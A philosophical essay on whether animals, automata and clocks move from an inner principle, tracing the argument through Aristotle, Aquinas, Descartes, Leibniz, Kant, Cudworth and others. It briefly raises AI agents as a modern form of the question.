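# Can a Machine Act on Its Own Principle? The Animal-Automaton Argument and Its Modern Forms

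## What it means to act on one's own principle

A thing acts on its own principle when the source of its action lies inside it and belongs to it. "Principle" here means a starting point, as the Greek *archē* does, not a moral rule. Most people would say that a dog moves itself when it gets up to drink, but hardly anyone would say this of a stone that rolls because someone pushed it. A clock is harder to classify because it ticks through the night untouched after its owner has wound it, yet does only what its maker built it to do.

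Philosophers have argued about this mostly in the case of animals. One old argument is that animals are machines because what moves them lies outside them. Descartes gave the best-known statement of that conclusion. An old reply is that instinct moves an animal from within, and that a creature moved from within is not a machine even if another intelligence directs it. The same dispute has returned over programmed computers and over AI agents, which are language models (programs trained on text to produce likely continuations) that work in a loop with software tools and take many steps towards a goal.

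Philosophers have thought the answer matters for both responsibility and moral standing. Coren (2019) argues in *Aristotle on Animal Self-Motion* that people hold an agent responsible for an act when the agent did it because it wanted to, even if much that shaped the act was beyond its control. As for moral standing, a thing that only passes on pushes from elsewhere seems to have no aims of its own for anyone to respect or thwart.

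### Natural things and artefacts

The classic statement of the idea comes from Aristotle's *Physics*, written some 2,300 years ago. Aristotle divides the things that exist into those that exist by nature and those that exist from other causes. The natural things are animals and their parts, plants, and what he took to be the simple bodies: earth, water, air and fire. Each has within itself a source of motion and of rest. By "motion" he means growing, shrinking and changing in quality as well as moving from place to place.

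A bed or a coat has no such source, at least not as a bed or a coat. A bed can move with nobody pushing it, as when it falls from a window, but it falls because it is a heavy mass of wood, not because it is a bed. A bundle of loose planks would fall in the same way.

A source of change counts as a thing's own only if it lies in the thing because of what the thing is. Being inside the thing is not enough. Aristotle's example is a doctor who cures himself. The medical skill that heals the patient is in the patient, but he does not have it because he is a patient. He has it because he also happens to be a doctor.

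People can disagree about what a thing's nature is. Aristotle reports Antiphon's argument that if someone planted a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, what came up would be wood, not a bed. Antiphon concluded that the bed's real nature is its material, and that the carpenter's arrangement of it is incidental. Aristotle replies that men, unlike beds, come from their own kind. Living things pass on their form, so form has the better claim to be a thing's nature.

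A stone pushed uphill gets its motion from whoever pushes it. A falling stone is harder to place, because earth is on the list of natural things and, in Aristotle's physics, heavy things tend downwards by nature. Later in the *Physics*, Aristotle denies that even the falling stone moves itself, for three reasons. An animal that can make itself walk can also make itself not walk, but a stone cannot stop its own fall. A self-mover would not be limited to one direction, the way fire is limited to going up. Self-motion also requires one part to cause the motion and another to undergo it, and a uniform lump has no distinct parts. The stone therefore contains a source of motion only in a weak sense, a source of undergoing motion and not of causing it. Its movers are whatever made it heavy and whatever removed its support, as someone who pulls away a pillar brings down a roof.

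### The animal that seems to start by itself

If the dog differs from the falling stone, its walk to the bowl ought to begin in the dog. Aristotle has doubts even about this. He wants to prove that motion has always existed, but an animal that lies completely still and then walks, with nothing pushing it, seems to start moving from nothing. Coren explains that this threatens the proof because, if a duck can start itself in this way, a motionless universe might have done so too.

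Aristotle argues in the eighth book of the *Physics* that a resting animal only appears still. Some part of it is always moving, and its environment may be what moves that part. Many motions enter the body from its surroundings, and some of them set intellect or appetite in motion, which then moves the whole animal. For example, a sleeping animal has no perceptive motion in it, yet some motion wakes it up. A few chapters later, he names air and food among the outside sources of motion. Animals sleep while they digest, then wake and move about once the nourishment has spread through the body, so their movement begins with the food. In the earlier chapter he still allows that an animal originates its own locomotion, though none of its other motions, but in the later one he writes that even locomotion is "not strictly originated by them".

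The observations make it likely that something is always going on inside a resting animal, but they don't show that the surroundings started it. He infers that, first saying it "may be" so and then that it "must" be. He needs the inference because his argument for eternal motion would fail if a motion could begin without an earlier one.

Scholars disagree about how much of the idea that animals move themselves Aristotle keeps. Several hold that he ends up rejecting it, a reading that Ferro disputes in *Aristotle on Self-Motion*. Waterlow (1978), in *Nature, Change and Agency in Aristotle's Physics*, argues that having an inner source of change never meant being independent of outside conditions, since no change is. She also argues that if outside conditions alone produced a change, its occurrence would be inexplicable, because a thing has to contribute something to its own changes.

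Coren compares a duck with a rag in a creek. The rag goes where the water carries it, while the duck can hold out against the current, climb onto a rock, or fly off to a particular spot that the wind did not determine. The duck still needs water or air to push against, and it depends on breathing and digestion that it does not control. Coren concludes that its motion can be both self-directed and dependent. That seems right, at least as an answer to the argument from surroundings, because the rag and the duck meet the same current, so the difference between them has to come from the duck.

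### Animals and automatic puppets

In *On the Motion of Animals*, Aristotle describes what happens between the outside stimulus and the first step, using a case very close to the thirsty dog. Appetite supplies one premise, "I want to drink", and perception, imagination or thought supplies the other, "this is drink". The animal then drinks at once, and the drinking takes the place of a conclusion.

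Aristotle compares the movements of animals with those of automatic puppets. A tiny movement releases the puppet's levers, the levers set its twisted strings going, and the rest follows from how the puppet is built. An animal's bones correspond to the levers and its sinews to the strings. He adds the example of a toy wagon, which the child riding it drives straight forward but which runs in a circle because its wheels are of unequal size.

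Aristotle's comparison with puppets would, by itself, make animals automata, devices that keep moving without a push at each step. But he immediately adds that an animal's parts change in quality as it moves, while a puppet's do not. A sensation, an imagining or an idea can warm or cool the animal's parts, which swell with warmth and shrink with cold. A slight change near the heart can cause blushing or shivering all over the body, much as a tiny movement of the rudder swings the prow a long way.

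Aristotle's physiology is obsolete, and swelling and shrinking would not do much to separate animals from machines anyway. He himself remarks that a wagon whose inner wheels alternately grew and shrank would still go round in its circle. What triggers the change matters more. People shudder at the mere thought of something frightening, whereas a puppet moves only when an actual movement releases its levers.

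Klaus Corcilius's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2025) divides the theory into three stages. The animal perceives or thinks of something it desires. Desire follows as a heating or chilling of the body. Desire then works through the inner parts until the limbs move. Corcilius insists that, strictly speaking, the dog's awareness of the water moves the dog, rather than the bowl of water itself. On this reading, the puppet comparison illustrates only how quickly and naturally the bodily events run once desire has begun, and is no evidence that desire itself comes from outside the animal.

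The theory also distinguishes self-motion from motion that only resembles it. A heart may pound at a sight without its owner wanting it to, and even against its owner's wishes. Corcilius describes such a motion as starting in the sense organs and passing to another part of the body through the centre, which only transmits it. In voluntary motion, the animal's cognition produces a desire, and the movement starts from that desire. The presence of a desire in an agent therefore does not show that the act came from it. Coren gives the example of a truck driver who would like to run someone over and then does so through a moment's distraction, so that her wish does not cause the death.

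### Three ways for the source to lie outside

In the examples so far, "outside" has meant three different things, and arguments about machines and animals go wrong when they confuse these meanings. An outside trigger is a stimulus or push from the surroundings that sets off a behaviour, such as the touch that starts the puppet. Outside design is the earlier work, by a maker, training or evolution, that fixed how the thing responds. Outside direction is steering by another mind during the action, as when a puppeteer pulls a marionette's strings. Aristotle's account of the falling stone comes close to separating trigger from design, since he gives the stone one mover that made it heavy and another that removed its support.

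Triggers, direction and design can have different sources, as they do in a clock. Once the owner winds the spring and sets the clock going, the spring drives the wheels, and a catch lets them turn one tooth at a time, which produces the tick. Nothing outside the clock pushes it at each tick, and no mind steers the hands, but the maker settled in advance how fast it would run and when it would strike. Whether the clock goes by itself therefore depends on whether we mean its triggers and direction or its design.

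| Case | Outside trigger | Outside design | Outside direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone that someone pushes | The push | None needed | None, once it rolls freely |
| Marionette | Each pull on the strings | The puppet-maker's work | The puppeteer, throughout |
| Aristotle's automatic puppet | One small movement at the start | The puppet-maker's work | None |
| Wound clock | None at each tick | The clockmaker's work | None |
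| Dog that gets up to drink | Perhaps the sight of water, perhaps an earlier meal | Whatever gave dogs their thirst and their legs | None that anyone can see |

An outside supply of energy cannot be what separates the clock from the dog. The clock gets its power from the person who winds it, but the dog gets its power from food, which Aristotle counts among the outside sources of animal motion. The ability to stop does not separate them cleanly either. A striking clock stops after the right number of strokes because its maker shaped a part to stop it. Anyone who wants to use Aristotle's test against the clock has to add that the stopping must come from the thing itself, and that brings back the question the test was supposed to answer.

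Finding or ruling out one kind of outside source therefore doesn't settle whether the others are present. An animal that began to move without a stimulus would have no outside trigger, but it could still have inherited all its responses. A dog that moved only in response to a stimulus might have nobody directing it.

Outside design is the hardest of the three to assess, because everything has some history that made it what it is. Plato had described the whole cosmos, animals included, as the work of a divine craftsman. Papandreou (2023), in *Aristotle's Building Blocks in the Physics*, argues that Aristotle can accept such a story without turning animals into artefacts. A thing's origin does not determine whether it has an inner source of behaviour once it exists. A dog made by a god would still be a natural being if it grew and moved from within. The wound clock is a difficulty for this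 proposal, because once made and wound, it also appears to run from within.

Galluzzo (2024), in *Automatic Puppets, Toy Carts, and Robots*, draws the line at purpose instead, arguing that even a complex automaton has no end of its own because its purpose depends on its creator's interests. Papandreou, by contrast, reads Aristotle as ascribing ends to artefacts in the full sense and arguing from the ends in artefacts to the ends in nature. If she is right, the clock cannot be denied its own principle of action on the grounds that it lacks an inner purpose.

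Aristotle's example of the doctor who cures himself suggests another way to exclude the clock from things that act on their own principle. A steel spring drives the wheels, but the same steel would push back just as hard outside the clock, so the push belongs to the clock as steel and not as a clock. The regular tick, however, depends on how the parts are arranged. One can credit that arrangement to the clock, which would not be a clock without it, or to the maker who devised it, and Aristotle's definition does not settle which. He could still answer that clocks do not produce clocks as humans produce humans. But mules do not produce mules, and they still get up to drink on their own, as dogs do.

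## Arguments that animals are machines moved from outside

Writers have called animals machines for two different reasons, which readers often confuse. One is that an animal has no mover of its own inside it, and the other is that an animal does not think. Neither reason implies the other. A plant, on Aristotle's account, has its own source of growth but no thoughts, and a creature could in principle think while something else moved its limbs.

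Set out in steps, the argument from a missing mover is:

1. If a thing moves in an orderly way and the source of its movement lies outside it, it is a machine.
2. The source of an animal's movement lies outside the animal.
3. So animals are machines.

Medieval theologians supplied the materials for this argument, although the most important of them rejected step 2. Descartes argued from missing thought instead.

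### Aquinas's arrows and clocks

In the eighth century, the Greek theologian John of Damascus wrote of creatures without reason, in *Exposition of the Orthodox Faith*, that "nature leads them rather than they nature". He held that such a creature rushes after whatever it longs for, whereas a human being can curb the appetite or indulge it. Five centuries later, in *De veritate*, Thomas Aquinas quotes him as saying more bluntly that brute animals "do not act but are only acted upon", which, taken literally, is step 2 of the argument.

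John's chapter gives little support to the literal reading. John is explaining why animals have no free will and why nobody should praise or blame them. The appetite that drives the animal is its own, and he does not mention an outside mover.

Aquinas compares animals with clocks in the *Summa Theologiae*, where he asks whether animals choose. In his example, a hound follows a stag to a place where three roads part. It sniffs at two of them, finds no scent and takes the third without sniffing, as though it had reasoned by elimination. Aquinas answers that an arrow also flies straight at its target as though it had reason, but the reason is the archer's. He says the same of clocks and all other engines that people build. Natural things are related to God's art as artificial things are to human art, so the order in the hound's behaviour is evidence of God's reason, not the hound's. He adds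 that animals with the same nature all act in the same way, and takes this as a sign that they don't choose.

An archer both pushes and aims an arrow, but a clock carries its own weight or spring and keeps running after the clockmaker has left. Aquinas's reply relies only on what arrows and clocks share, which is that the intelligence they display belongs to somebody else. That amounts to outside design, but it leaves open where the hound's running starts. The uniformity of hounds does not settle this either, since a pattern common to all of them could still work from inside each one.

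In fact, Aquinas writes in *De veritate* that natural things have a principle of their own inclination within them, so that in a way they "go themselves" towards their ends. He deals with the formula from John by distinguishing two senses of "act". Animals do not act in the strict sense, which requires dominion over one's action, but they do act in the ordinary sense of performing an action. He also says it is foolish to think that God does the heating in a fire while the fire does nothing, because this denies things their natural operations.

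Aquinas thinks animals lack control over their own judgements. A sheep that sees a wolf has to fear it and flee. Experience can change what an animal judges, as when a dog remembers a beating and afterwards obeys from fear, but the animal will always accept or reject in the same way whatever meets it in the same way. Only a creature with reason can judge its own judgements. Aquinas concludes in *De veritate* that when something extrinsic determines a creature's judgement, neither its appetite nor its movement is fully in its power. This is as near as he comes to placing the source of an animal's movement outside it, but he places there only whatever fixed the sheep's judgement of wolves, and still attributes the fear and the running to the sheep.

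### What moves Gómez Pereira's animals

The Spanish physician Gómez Pereira published a mechanical theory of animals in his 1554 book *Antoniana Margarita*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gómez Pereira* explains, he argued that if animals perceived things and acted on what they perceived, they would have reason. An animal that recognised an enemy would have to form the proposition that an enemy was there, and one that ran from every fire after meeting a few would have concluded that all fire burns. Animals would then also have indivisible and immortal souls like human ones. Pereira found this unacceptable and inferred that animals perceive nothing. His case for mechanism therefore rests on animals' lack of thought, even though he wrote before Descartes was born.

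He still had to explain what moves an animal if perception does not, and much of his explanation lies outside the animal. An object within sight or hearing alters the sense organs, and he calls this alteration a species. It travels along the nerves to the brain and activates the places where the motor nerves begin, and these nerves make the muscles contract or stretch. Rodríguez Donís, in *Sobre la inteligencia animal*, likewise summarises the theory as saying that animals neither feel nor think, and that the species that come from bodies move them.

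But Pereira also noticed that the same animal drinks from a pool on one occasion and ignores it on another, and he explained the difference by thirst. In his account, objects leave traces at the back of the brain that remain after the objects are gone. A stimulus from inside or outside the body can send a trace forward, and the trace then produces the movement the object would have produced. A parrot repeats the word it has heard most often because frequent repetition makes a trace more mobile. For instincts, such as a cat's pursuit of a mouse, he appealed to nature as a general regulator, which explains very little.

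In Pereira's theory, then, animals often need an outside trigger to move, but the trigger works together with the animal's own thirst, memory and training. He ranked animal movements above the movement of metal toward a magnet, which he thought invariable. His theory supports step 2 better than anything in Aquinas does, but only for triggers and only for some movements.

### Descartes's argument from missing thought

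The writer of *Brute*, an article in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* of 1797, asserts that Descartes took his doctrine from Pereira. Descartes said that he had never read the book, as Cohen (1936) notes in *Descartes and Henry More on the Beast-Machine*, and his argument is in any case different in its details. Newman (2001), in *Unmasking Descartes's Case for the Bete Machine Doctrine*, reconstructs it as a probable argument in four steps:

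1. Purely mechanical causes are enough to explain everything that animals do, apart from what looks like reasoning.
2. Mechanical causes also explain the apparent reasoning of animals better than a faculty of reason would.
3. We should do without entities that explain nothing.
4. So we should do without souls in animals, and therefore without consciousness in them.

Descartes's support for step 1 comes from physiology. In the *Treatise on Man*, which he wrote in the early 1630s, he imagines that God makes a statue of earth as much like a human body as possible, with all the parts it needs to walk, eat and breathe but no soul. Real human bodies also do much without the soul directing them. The heart beats without our willing it, and our hands fly up to protect the head before we decide to move them. In a 1649 letter to the Cambridge philosopher Henry More, he added the example of convulsions,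 in which the body moves without the will, often more violently than it usually moves when we will it to.

These cases show that a body can move without thought, but not that the same means could produce the cunning of a fox. Descartes mainly just assured More that he could "most easily" explain that cunning. When More asked for the explanation, Descartes replied that he was not sure he would ever publish the rest of his philosophy, because it depended on many experiments he might not have the chance to make.

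Step 2 rests on two tests in the fifth part of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), which Hatfield (2008) sets out in *Animals*. The first is speech, which parrots and magpies fail because they can pronounce words but cannot show that they are thinking what they say. The second is general competence, which bees fail because they build honeycombs better than people could but fail at many other tasks. Descartes calls reason "a universal instrument" that serves in all kinds of situations, and he concludes that the bees' skill comes from the arrangement of their organs.

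Descartes's clock example is part of his test of general competence. A clock made only of wheels and weights measures time more correctly than people do with all their wisdom, but nobody thinks the clock wise, so great skill at one task is no evidence of reason. In a 1646 letter to the Marquess of Newcastle, he likewise compares the arrival of swallows in spring to a clock striking the hour. Aquinas had used the clock to show that someone else's reason lies behind an orderly movement, whereas Descartes uses it to show that the moving thing needs no reason of its own. His argument therefore doesn't depend on who wound the clock or where its weights hang.

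Newman argues that a creature that fails the tests for thought is acting mechanically, but one that passes might be a machine too, because Descartes thought that a mechanism could imitate the effects of reason. Similarly, the last domino in a row falls the same way whether a lever or a person's will started the row. This reading is hard to reconcile with the letter to More of February 1649, in which Descartes calls language the one certain sign of thought hidden in a body.

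For step 3, Newman points to the *Principles of Philosophy*, in which Descartes prefers mechanical explanations to the "strange objects" of scholastic philosophers, such as substantial forms. If the arrangement of a sheep's organs already explains why it flees, a sensitive soul adds nothing to the explanation.

None of Descartes's arguments that animals are machines, whether in the *Discourse*, the letter to Newcastle or the letters to More, depends on their being moved from outside. He comes closest in a letter of 1638, where he says that the likeness between animals' actions and ours leads people to suppose, wrongly in his view, that animals "act by an interior principle like the one within ourselves". But the principle he denies to animals is a soul with feelings and passions like ours, and an animal could have some other interior principle.

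Descartes thinks a machine can have the source of its movements inside it. He tells More that our movements have two sources, a thinking soul and a mechanical one that depends on the shape of the organs and on the "animal spirits", a fine fluid he believed ran through the nerves. Animals have only the mechanical source, but it is inside them. He also grants them life, which he attributes solely to the heat of the heart. In the *Treatise on Man* this heat is a fire like the fires in lifeless bodies, and it drives the blood and the spirits. In *The Passions of the Soul* (1649) he compares a living body with a watch that someone has wound and that therefore has within itself the bodily principle of its movements.

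Descartes did not need an outside designer either. Officially, he accepted that God had made the animals, and he told More that since people can build automata, nature ought to produce much better ones. But according to Hatfield, he also tried to explain how the first animals formed from matter moving by mechanical laws, with God only creating the matter and setting it in motion. He never published an account of how this happened. If he had succeeded, his animals would have been machines that nobody had designed piece by piece.

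Nicolas Malebranche, a French priest and follower of Descartes, placed the intelligence behind animals' behavior outside them. Strickland (2013), in *God's creatures?*, reconstructs his argument from *The Search after Truth* (1674–5). Animals act with great regularity, and regularity is a mark of intelligence, so some intelligence must lie behind what they do. It cannot be their own, because animals are more regular than we are, and the smallest animal or even a seed would then have more intelligence than the most spiritual of men. It must therefore belong to God, who constructed their bodies. The argument resembles Aquinas's comparison of animals to clocks, except that Malebranche's animals have no souls. At most, it shows that animals were designed from outside, not that they are moved from outside. Malebranche also believed that God is the only true cause of every movement, but that includes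 the movement of human limbs, so it cannot be what makes animals machines.

### More's dog and the neighbour who might be a machine

Henry More admired Descartes above all other philosophers, but he hated the doctrine that animals are machines more than anything else in Descartes's work. In a letter of December 1648, translated by Cohen, he wrote that it turned the whole race of animals into "marble statues and machines". He asked how a parrot could imitate our voices if it did not hear them. He also could not see why a starving dog that has snatched some food would slink off with its head down, greet nobody and watch for anyone who might punish it, unless it had some awareness of its misdeed.

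Descartes replied that the arrangement of animals' parts could explain whatever they do to get food, to mate or out of fear. He conceded that, although nobody can prove that animals think, nobody can prove that they do not, because the human mind cannot reach into their hearts. This was milder than his earlier claim, in replies to critics of his *Meditations*, to have given a proof that no one had refuted.

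Henry More objected to the speech test. He said that dogs answer yes with their tails and touch their master's elbow with a paw when he has forgotten to feed them at table. He also pointed out that babies do not speak for months, yet Descartes took them to have rational souls. Descartes replied that tail-wagging is a movement that accompanies a passion, not language. He said he would not credit babies with minds if he did not see that they had the same nature as adults, whereas no animal ever grows up to give a certain sign of thought. This answer is reasonable, but it changes the test, because a baby now passes if other members of its kind can speak. An individual's silence therefore does not prove that it lacks a mind.

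More believed the real motive was theological. If whatever thinks has an immortal soul, then either animals are immortal or they don't think. He asked why Descartes had not granted them immortality, as Plato and Pythagoras had. Descartes answered that all worms, gnats and caterpillars were less likely to have immortal souls than to move like machines. Later Cartesians added an argument from divine justice. As Strickland reports, Nicolas Poisson reasoned in 1670 that a just God could not create innocent creatures that suffer, and that animals with souls would be such creatures. Such arguments show what a believer would have to give up by granting that animals feel, but they are evidence that animals don't feel only for someone who already accepts the theology.

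The two men also meant different things by "soul". Cohen observes that Descartes meant the mind, while More meant whatever makes a thing live, grow and sense. More came to agree that animals have no free and reflective reason, but he still believed that they had a living principle of their own, which no mechanism could replace. The speech test cannot show whether animals have such a principle.

The *Britannica* article of 1797 lists a number of Cartesian arguments and rejects all of them. These cite habits that run without attention, the involuntary movements that keep us balanced on a narrow plank, and a celebrated chess-playing automaton, which actually had a human player hidden inside. The article objects that such cases show at most that God could have made animals as machines, not that he did. It adds that the same reasoning would apply equally to people. Each of us is conscious of his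 own thoughts and not of his neighbour's, and God could as easily build a machine that acts like a man as one that acts like a beast, so "every man might prove his neighbour to be an inanimate machine". The article also cites a German treatise by a Professor Bergman and remarks that an elephant might as well take us for machines because we walk on two feet.

Descartes had an answer to this objection, because the neighbour, unlike the dog, can talk. The *Britannica* article leaves the speech test out of its list, which makes the objection look stronger than it is. But if Newman is right that talking does not prove the presence of reason, then speech does not prove that the neighbour thinks. Descartes then has to rely on the reply he gave about babies, that each of us knows one human being who thinks, and the neighbour is of the same kind.

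The objection is stronger against the argument from a missing mover. The neighbour, like a dog, gets up because he is thirsty, and his thirst has causes that trace back to things outside his body. If that is enough to put the source of the dog's movement outside the dog, it also puts the source of the neighbour's movement outside the neighbour, even though he can speak.

### The spring inside the clock

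A wound clock has its spring inside it. If an inner mover is simply one located inside the thing it moves, then the clock has one, and step 1 of the argument from a missing mover no longer covers one of the most familiar machines. If "inner" means more than location, we need to know what else it means before we can tell whether a dog has an inner mover. Leibniz, Clarke and Kant each defined it differently.

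In his *New System* of 1695, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz held that no created substance acts on any other, and that each soul produces all its perceptions in order out of its own nature. These perceptions match what happens in the soul's body because God made the two agree from the start, like a pair of clocks built so well that they always show the same time. Leibniz called such a soul a spiritual automaton. God designed it, but nothing outside it triggers its perceptions or directs it as it goes along.

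Pierre Bayle, a French philosopher living in Rotterdam, attacked Leibniz's theory in his *Historical and Critical Dictionary* without defending a rival theory of animals. Muratori (2015), in *Between Machinery and Rationality*, quotes his verdict that the extreme opinions about animal souls are either absurd or very dangerous and that the middle position is untenable. In the first edition, Bayle imagines a hungry dog enjoying some bread when someone hits it with a stick. He can understand why the dog passes from pleasure to pain if the blow causes the change. On Leibniz's theory, however, the dog's soul would have felt the pain at that moment even if there had been no stick and nothing else in the world except God. Bayle thought that a simple thing left to itself would stay as it was.

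Leibniz answered that a soul is never in a state that simple. Along with the taste of the bread, he thought, the dog has countless faint perceptions of its surroundings, including the movements bringing the stick down, and the pain arises from these perceptions. This answers the objection about how a simple thing can change, provided one accepts that the dog has perceptions it does not notice. No observation of the dog could confirm this, because a dog that feels pain when the stick hits it looks the same on both theories.

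In the second edition, of 1702, Bayle turned to the body, arguing that if souls have no influence on bodies, Julius Caesar's body must have walked to the Senate and given all its speeches by mechanism alone. He asked readers to imagine an unaware ship with no crew and nobody steering it. For years it adjusts to every change of wind, avoids rocks, anchors where it should and puts into port when it needs to. Bayle doubted that even God could give a ship such a power, and he thought Caesar's body would be even more astonishing.

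Leibniz replied that a man could certainly build a machine that walked through a town for a while and turned at the right street corners. A greater mind could foresee and provide for more obstacles, so the ship was only a harder problem of the same sort. This is a fair reply to Bayle's claim that such a ship is impossible. But the builder would have determined every turn of the rudder in advance by forecasting the weather. Most people would therefore hesitate to say that the ship was sailing on its own principle, even though its source of movement was on board.

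Leibniz therefore needed another way to separate a dog from a clock, and he found it in how each is put together. The tooth of a brass wheel is just a piece of brass, he says in the *Monadology* (1714), while a living body is a machine even in its smallest parts, and a single soul makes it one thing instead of a heap. But on his account, step 2 of the argument from a missing mover is false of every soul, and the word "automaton" applies to human souls as well.

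### Clarke and Collins on starting a motion

Samuel Clarke, an English theologian, thought that a thing has its own principle only if it can begin a motion rather than just pass one on. A clock's spring only passes on the push of the hand that wound it. Clarke defended this view in 1717 against Anthony Collins, who had argued in *A Philosophical Inquiry Concerning Human Liberty* that everything people do is necessary.

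Collins used animals to argue that people act from necessity. Everyone supposes that sheep do, he wrote, yet they stand still or skip about as they please, hesitate over which way to go, and eat more or less according to their mood. He could see no difference between this and human conduct that would make the sheep necessary agents and their shepherd a free one. But he distinguished both from a clock, which is subject to mechanical necessity because it lacks sensation and intelligence, whereas reasons and sensations determine what a man does.

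Clarke answered that this difference is irrelevant. If reasons and sensations produce the act, the man only undergoes it, and a thing that only undergoes its movements is not an agent, whatever it feels during them. Clarke held that a motive is merely the occasion on which a person moves himself. He accepted Collins's comparison with sheep but drew the opposite conclusion from it, that every living creature that acts, including children and beasts, moves itself. The beating of the heart is necessary, but it is not an action. People have the same physical power of self-motion as sheep, but people also have a sense of moral good and evil.

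Clarke disagrees with Descartes about animals because he sets a higher standard for an inner mover. The heart's fire, which kept the Cartesian animal going, would not meet it. To show that self-movers are possible, he argues that something must begin motion, since an endless chain of things that each received their motion would leave it with no source. If God has this power to begin motion, he could without contradiction have given some of it to creatures.

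The argument shows at most that there is one beginner of motion, not that a sheep is another. For human beings, Clarke relied on experience, since our actions seem to us exactly as they would if we did begin them. He admitted that this was not strict proof, but thought the remaining doubt no more serious than doubt about whether the material world exists. Collins could reply that our actions would seem the same if they had causes we had not noticed. Aristotle had said much the same about the resting animal. Neither Clarke nor Collins described anything a sheep might do that would settle whether it begins its own motion.

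### Kant's turnspit

Immanuel Kant thought that neither the location of an act's causes nor a smooth inner mechanism could make the act free. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) he rejects as a "wretched subterfuge" the proposal that an act is free when its causes lie inside the agent. By that standard, he says, a stone in flight is free, because nothing pushes it on the way, and so are the hands of a clock. If our freedom were only of this kind, he argues, it would be no better than that of a turnspit, a kitchen machine for roasting meat, which also moves by itself once wound up.

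Kant's targets include Leibniz, whose spiritual automaton he mentions by name. It makes no difference to Kant whether wheels or ideas drive the automaton. If each state follows by necessity from the one before, then what I do now follows from a past that is no longer in my power, even if that past took place inside me. This explains what was unsatisfying about Leibniz's ship. Its mechanism is entirely on board, but its course is already fixed when it sails.

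No creature we can observe would meet Kant's standard of independence from the whole past, because everything in time comes after something else. Kant accepts this and claims freedom for human beings only as they are in themselves, outside the order of time. His ground is that we know we are under a moral law, and could not be if we were unable to obey it. A reader who rejects this view must either accept that we have only the freedom of a turnspit or find a standard that requires more than an internal spring but less than independence from the whole past. Aquinas's power to judge one's own judgements is one candidate, since a creature might have it without being independent of its past.

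Kant denied that animals have free will, because he thought that their impulses necessitate what they do, but he did not infer that they are machines. In a note to the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), he compared the building work of beavers with that of people and concluded that animals act on representations, and so are not machines as Descartes supposed. Together, these views imply that a dog gets up to drink because of how it represents the water, but is no more free than the turnspit.

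## Instinct as an inner principle directed by another intelligence

One old reply to the view that animals are machines is that an animal has its own mover inside it, while the knowledge and purpose behind its instinctive acts belong to someone else. Defenders of animals who give this reply accept that animals mostly don't know what they are doing, whereas Henry More claimed that his guilty dog did.

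A wound clock also fits this description, so anyone who gives the reply has to explain either how an animal's mover differs from a spring or what the outside intelligence does that a clockmaker does not.

### Cudworth's plastic nature

Ralph Cudworth taught at Cambridge and, like More, rejected Descartes's animal machines. His *True Intellectual System of the Universe* (1678) contains a long digression on how animals' bodies come to be so well made. *Cudworth's Digression On Plastic Nature* considers two explanations. Either particles of matter fall into place with no mind guiding them, or God forms every gnat and mite "as it were with his own Hands".

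He finds the first absurd, because a carpenter asked about a carving would not say that his chisels happened to land here and there on the wood. He gives several arguments against the second. It would be beneath God to do every trifling job in person, as it would have been beneath the King of Persia. An omnipotent workman would not need the slow growth we see in living things, and he would never produce the "Errors and Bungles" that occur when the material is unsuitable. Natural things would also do nothing "by any Inward Principle of their own".

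Cudworth therefore places a third thing between God and matter, which he calls plastic nature because it shapes things. It works on matter from inside, as if the shipbuilder's skill were in the timber. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ralph Cudworth* (2021) describes it as a faint copy of the divine mind that acts without awareness. Cudworth saw nothing odd in that, because he thought equating the soul's activity with consciousness led to the absurd conclusion that we are conscious even when asleep. Plastic nature cannot choose or use discretion, and a higher providence sometimes overrules it.

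This view grants the animal a lot, because what forms its body is alive, active and distinct from God. But the evidence for it is thin. Slow growth and failures count against an omnipotent workman who does everything in person, but we would also expect them if there were no workman. Cudworth argues that laws of motion cannot carry themselves out, and that not even a stone could fall "merely by the Force of a Verbal Law". At most, this shows that something has to move the stone, not that whatever moves it pursues an end.

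### Fénelon's watch

François Fénelon, a French archbishop, also credited animals with an inner source of movement, but he still called them machines. In *Of the Instinct of the Animal*, a chapter of a work on the existence of God, he describes a spring in every animal that gathers its strength and speed when danger comes suddenly. He doesn't discuss whether animals reason, because his argument does not depend on it. A rope-dancer who began to reason about the laws of balance would fall off the rope. If people keep their balance without reasoning, a hunted animal's leaps and turns need not come from reasoning either, however clever the animal is.

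Fénelon concludes that the wisdom in these movements belongs to the animal's maker. He imagines a watch that slips away or defends itself when someone tries to break it. We would admire the watchmaker, he says, and explain nothing by talking about the watch's instinct. In another chapter, *Sentiments of some of the Ancients*, he discusses the belief, which Virgil expressed in verse about bees, that a divine spirit acts in animals as souls act in bodies. He thinks the ancients' only mistake was to credit the work with its maker's skill.

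According to Strickland, Fénelon saw instinct as an impulse that God instilled in animals through their dispositions. On this view, God designs the animal but need not direct it as it acts. The rope-dancer is a poor example of this, however, because he had to learn to balance. His skill no longer requires thought, but it is his own because he acquired it through practice. To attribute an animal's skill to another mind, one needs cases in which the animal never learned it.

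### God at work in the creature

In the last query of his *Opticks*, as reproduced in *Isaac Newton (1642-1727)*, Isaac Newton writes that the instinct of brutes and insects can only be the effect of the wisdom and skill of an ever-living agent, who is present everywhere and moves bodies by his will. But he mentions instinct in the same sentence as the "first Contrivance" of eyes, ears, wings and other organs, and hardly anyone thinks God designs an eye anew each time it sees. The passage therefore fits the view that God designed instinct at least as well as the view that he directs it.

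Joseph Addison was plainer in number 120 of his paper *The Spectator* (1711), where he called instinct "the immediate direction of Providence", as Strickland reports. He compared it with whatever draws all matter towards its proper centre. But if that comparison is right, God moves a bee as he moves a falling stone, so his direction cannot distinguish living things from lifeless ones.

### Bougeant's devils

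The French Jesuit Guillaume-Hyacinthe Bougeant took the idea of another intelligence inside the animal to an extreme, proposing in 1739 that the souls of beasts are devils. The *Britannica* article *Brute* quotes his reasoning. God had condemned the rebel angels, but the Church had not settled whether their punishment had begun. Bougeant supposed that it would wait until the Last Judgement, and that God did not want so many spirits to be useless in the meantime. In his account, God left some to tempt mankind and used the others to make "millions of beasts of all kinds".

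Bougeant could then allow that beasts think, remember and plan ahead, though less well than we do because their organs are coarser. He could also explain their suffering by their guilt. Few people took him seriously. The *Britannica* writer replied that animals are capable of gratitude and love, which devils are not. He added that humans have the same bad passions as beasts, so by Bougeant's reasoning we would be devils too.

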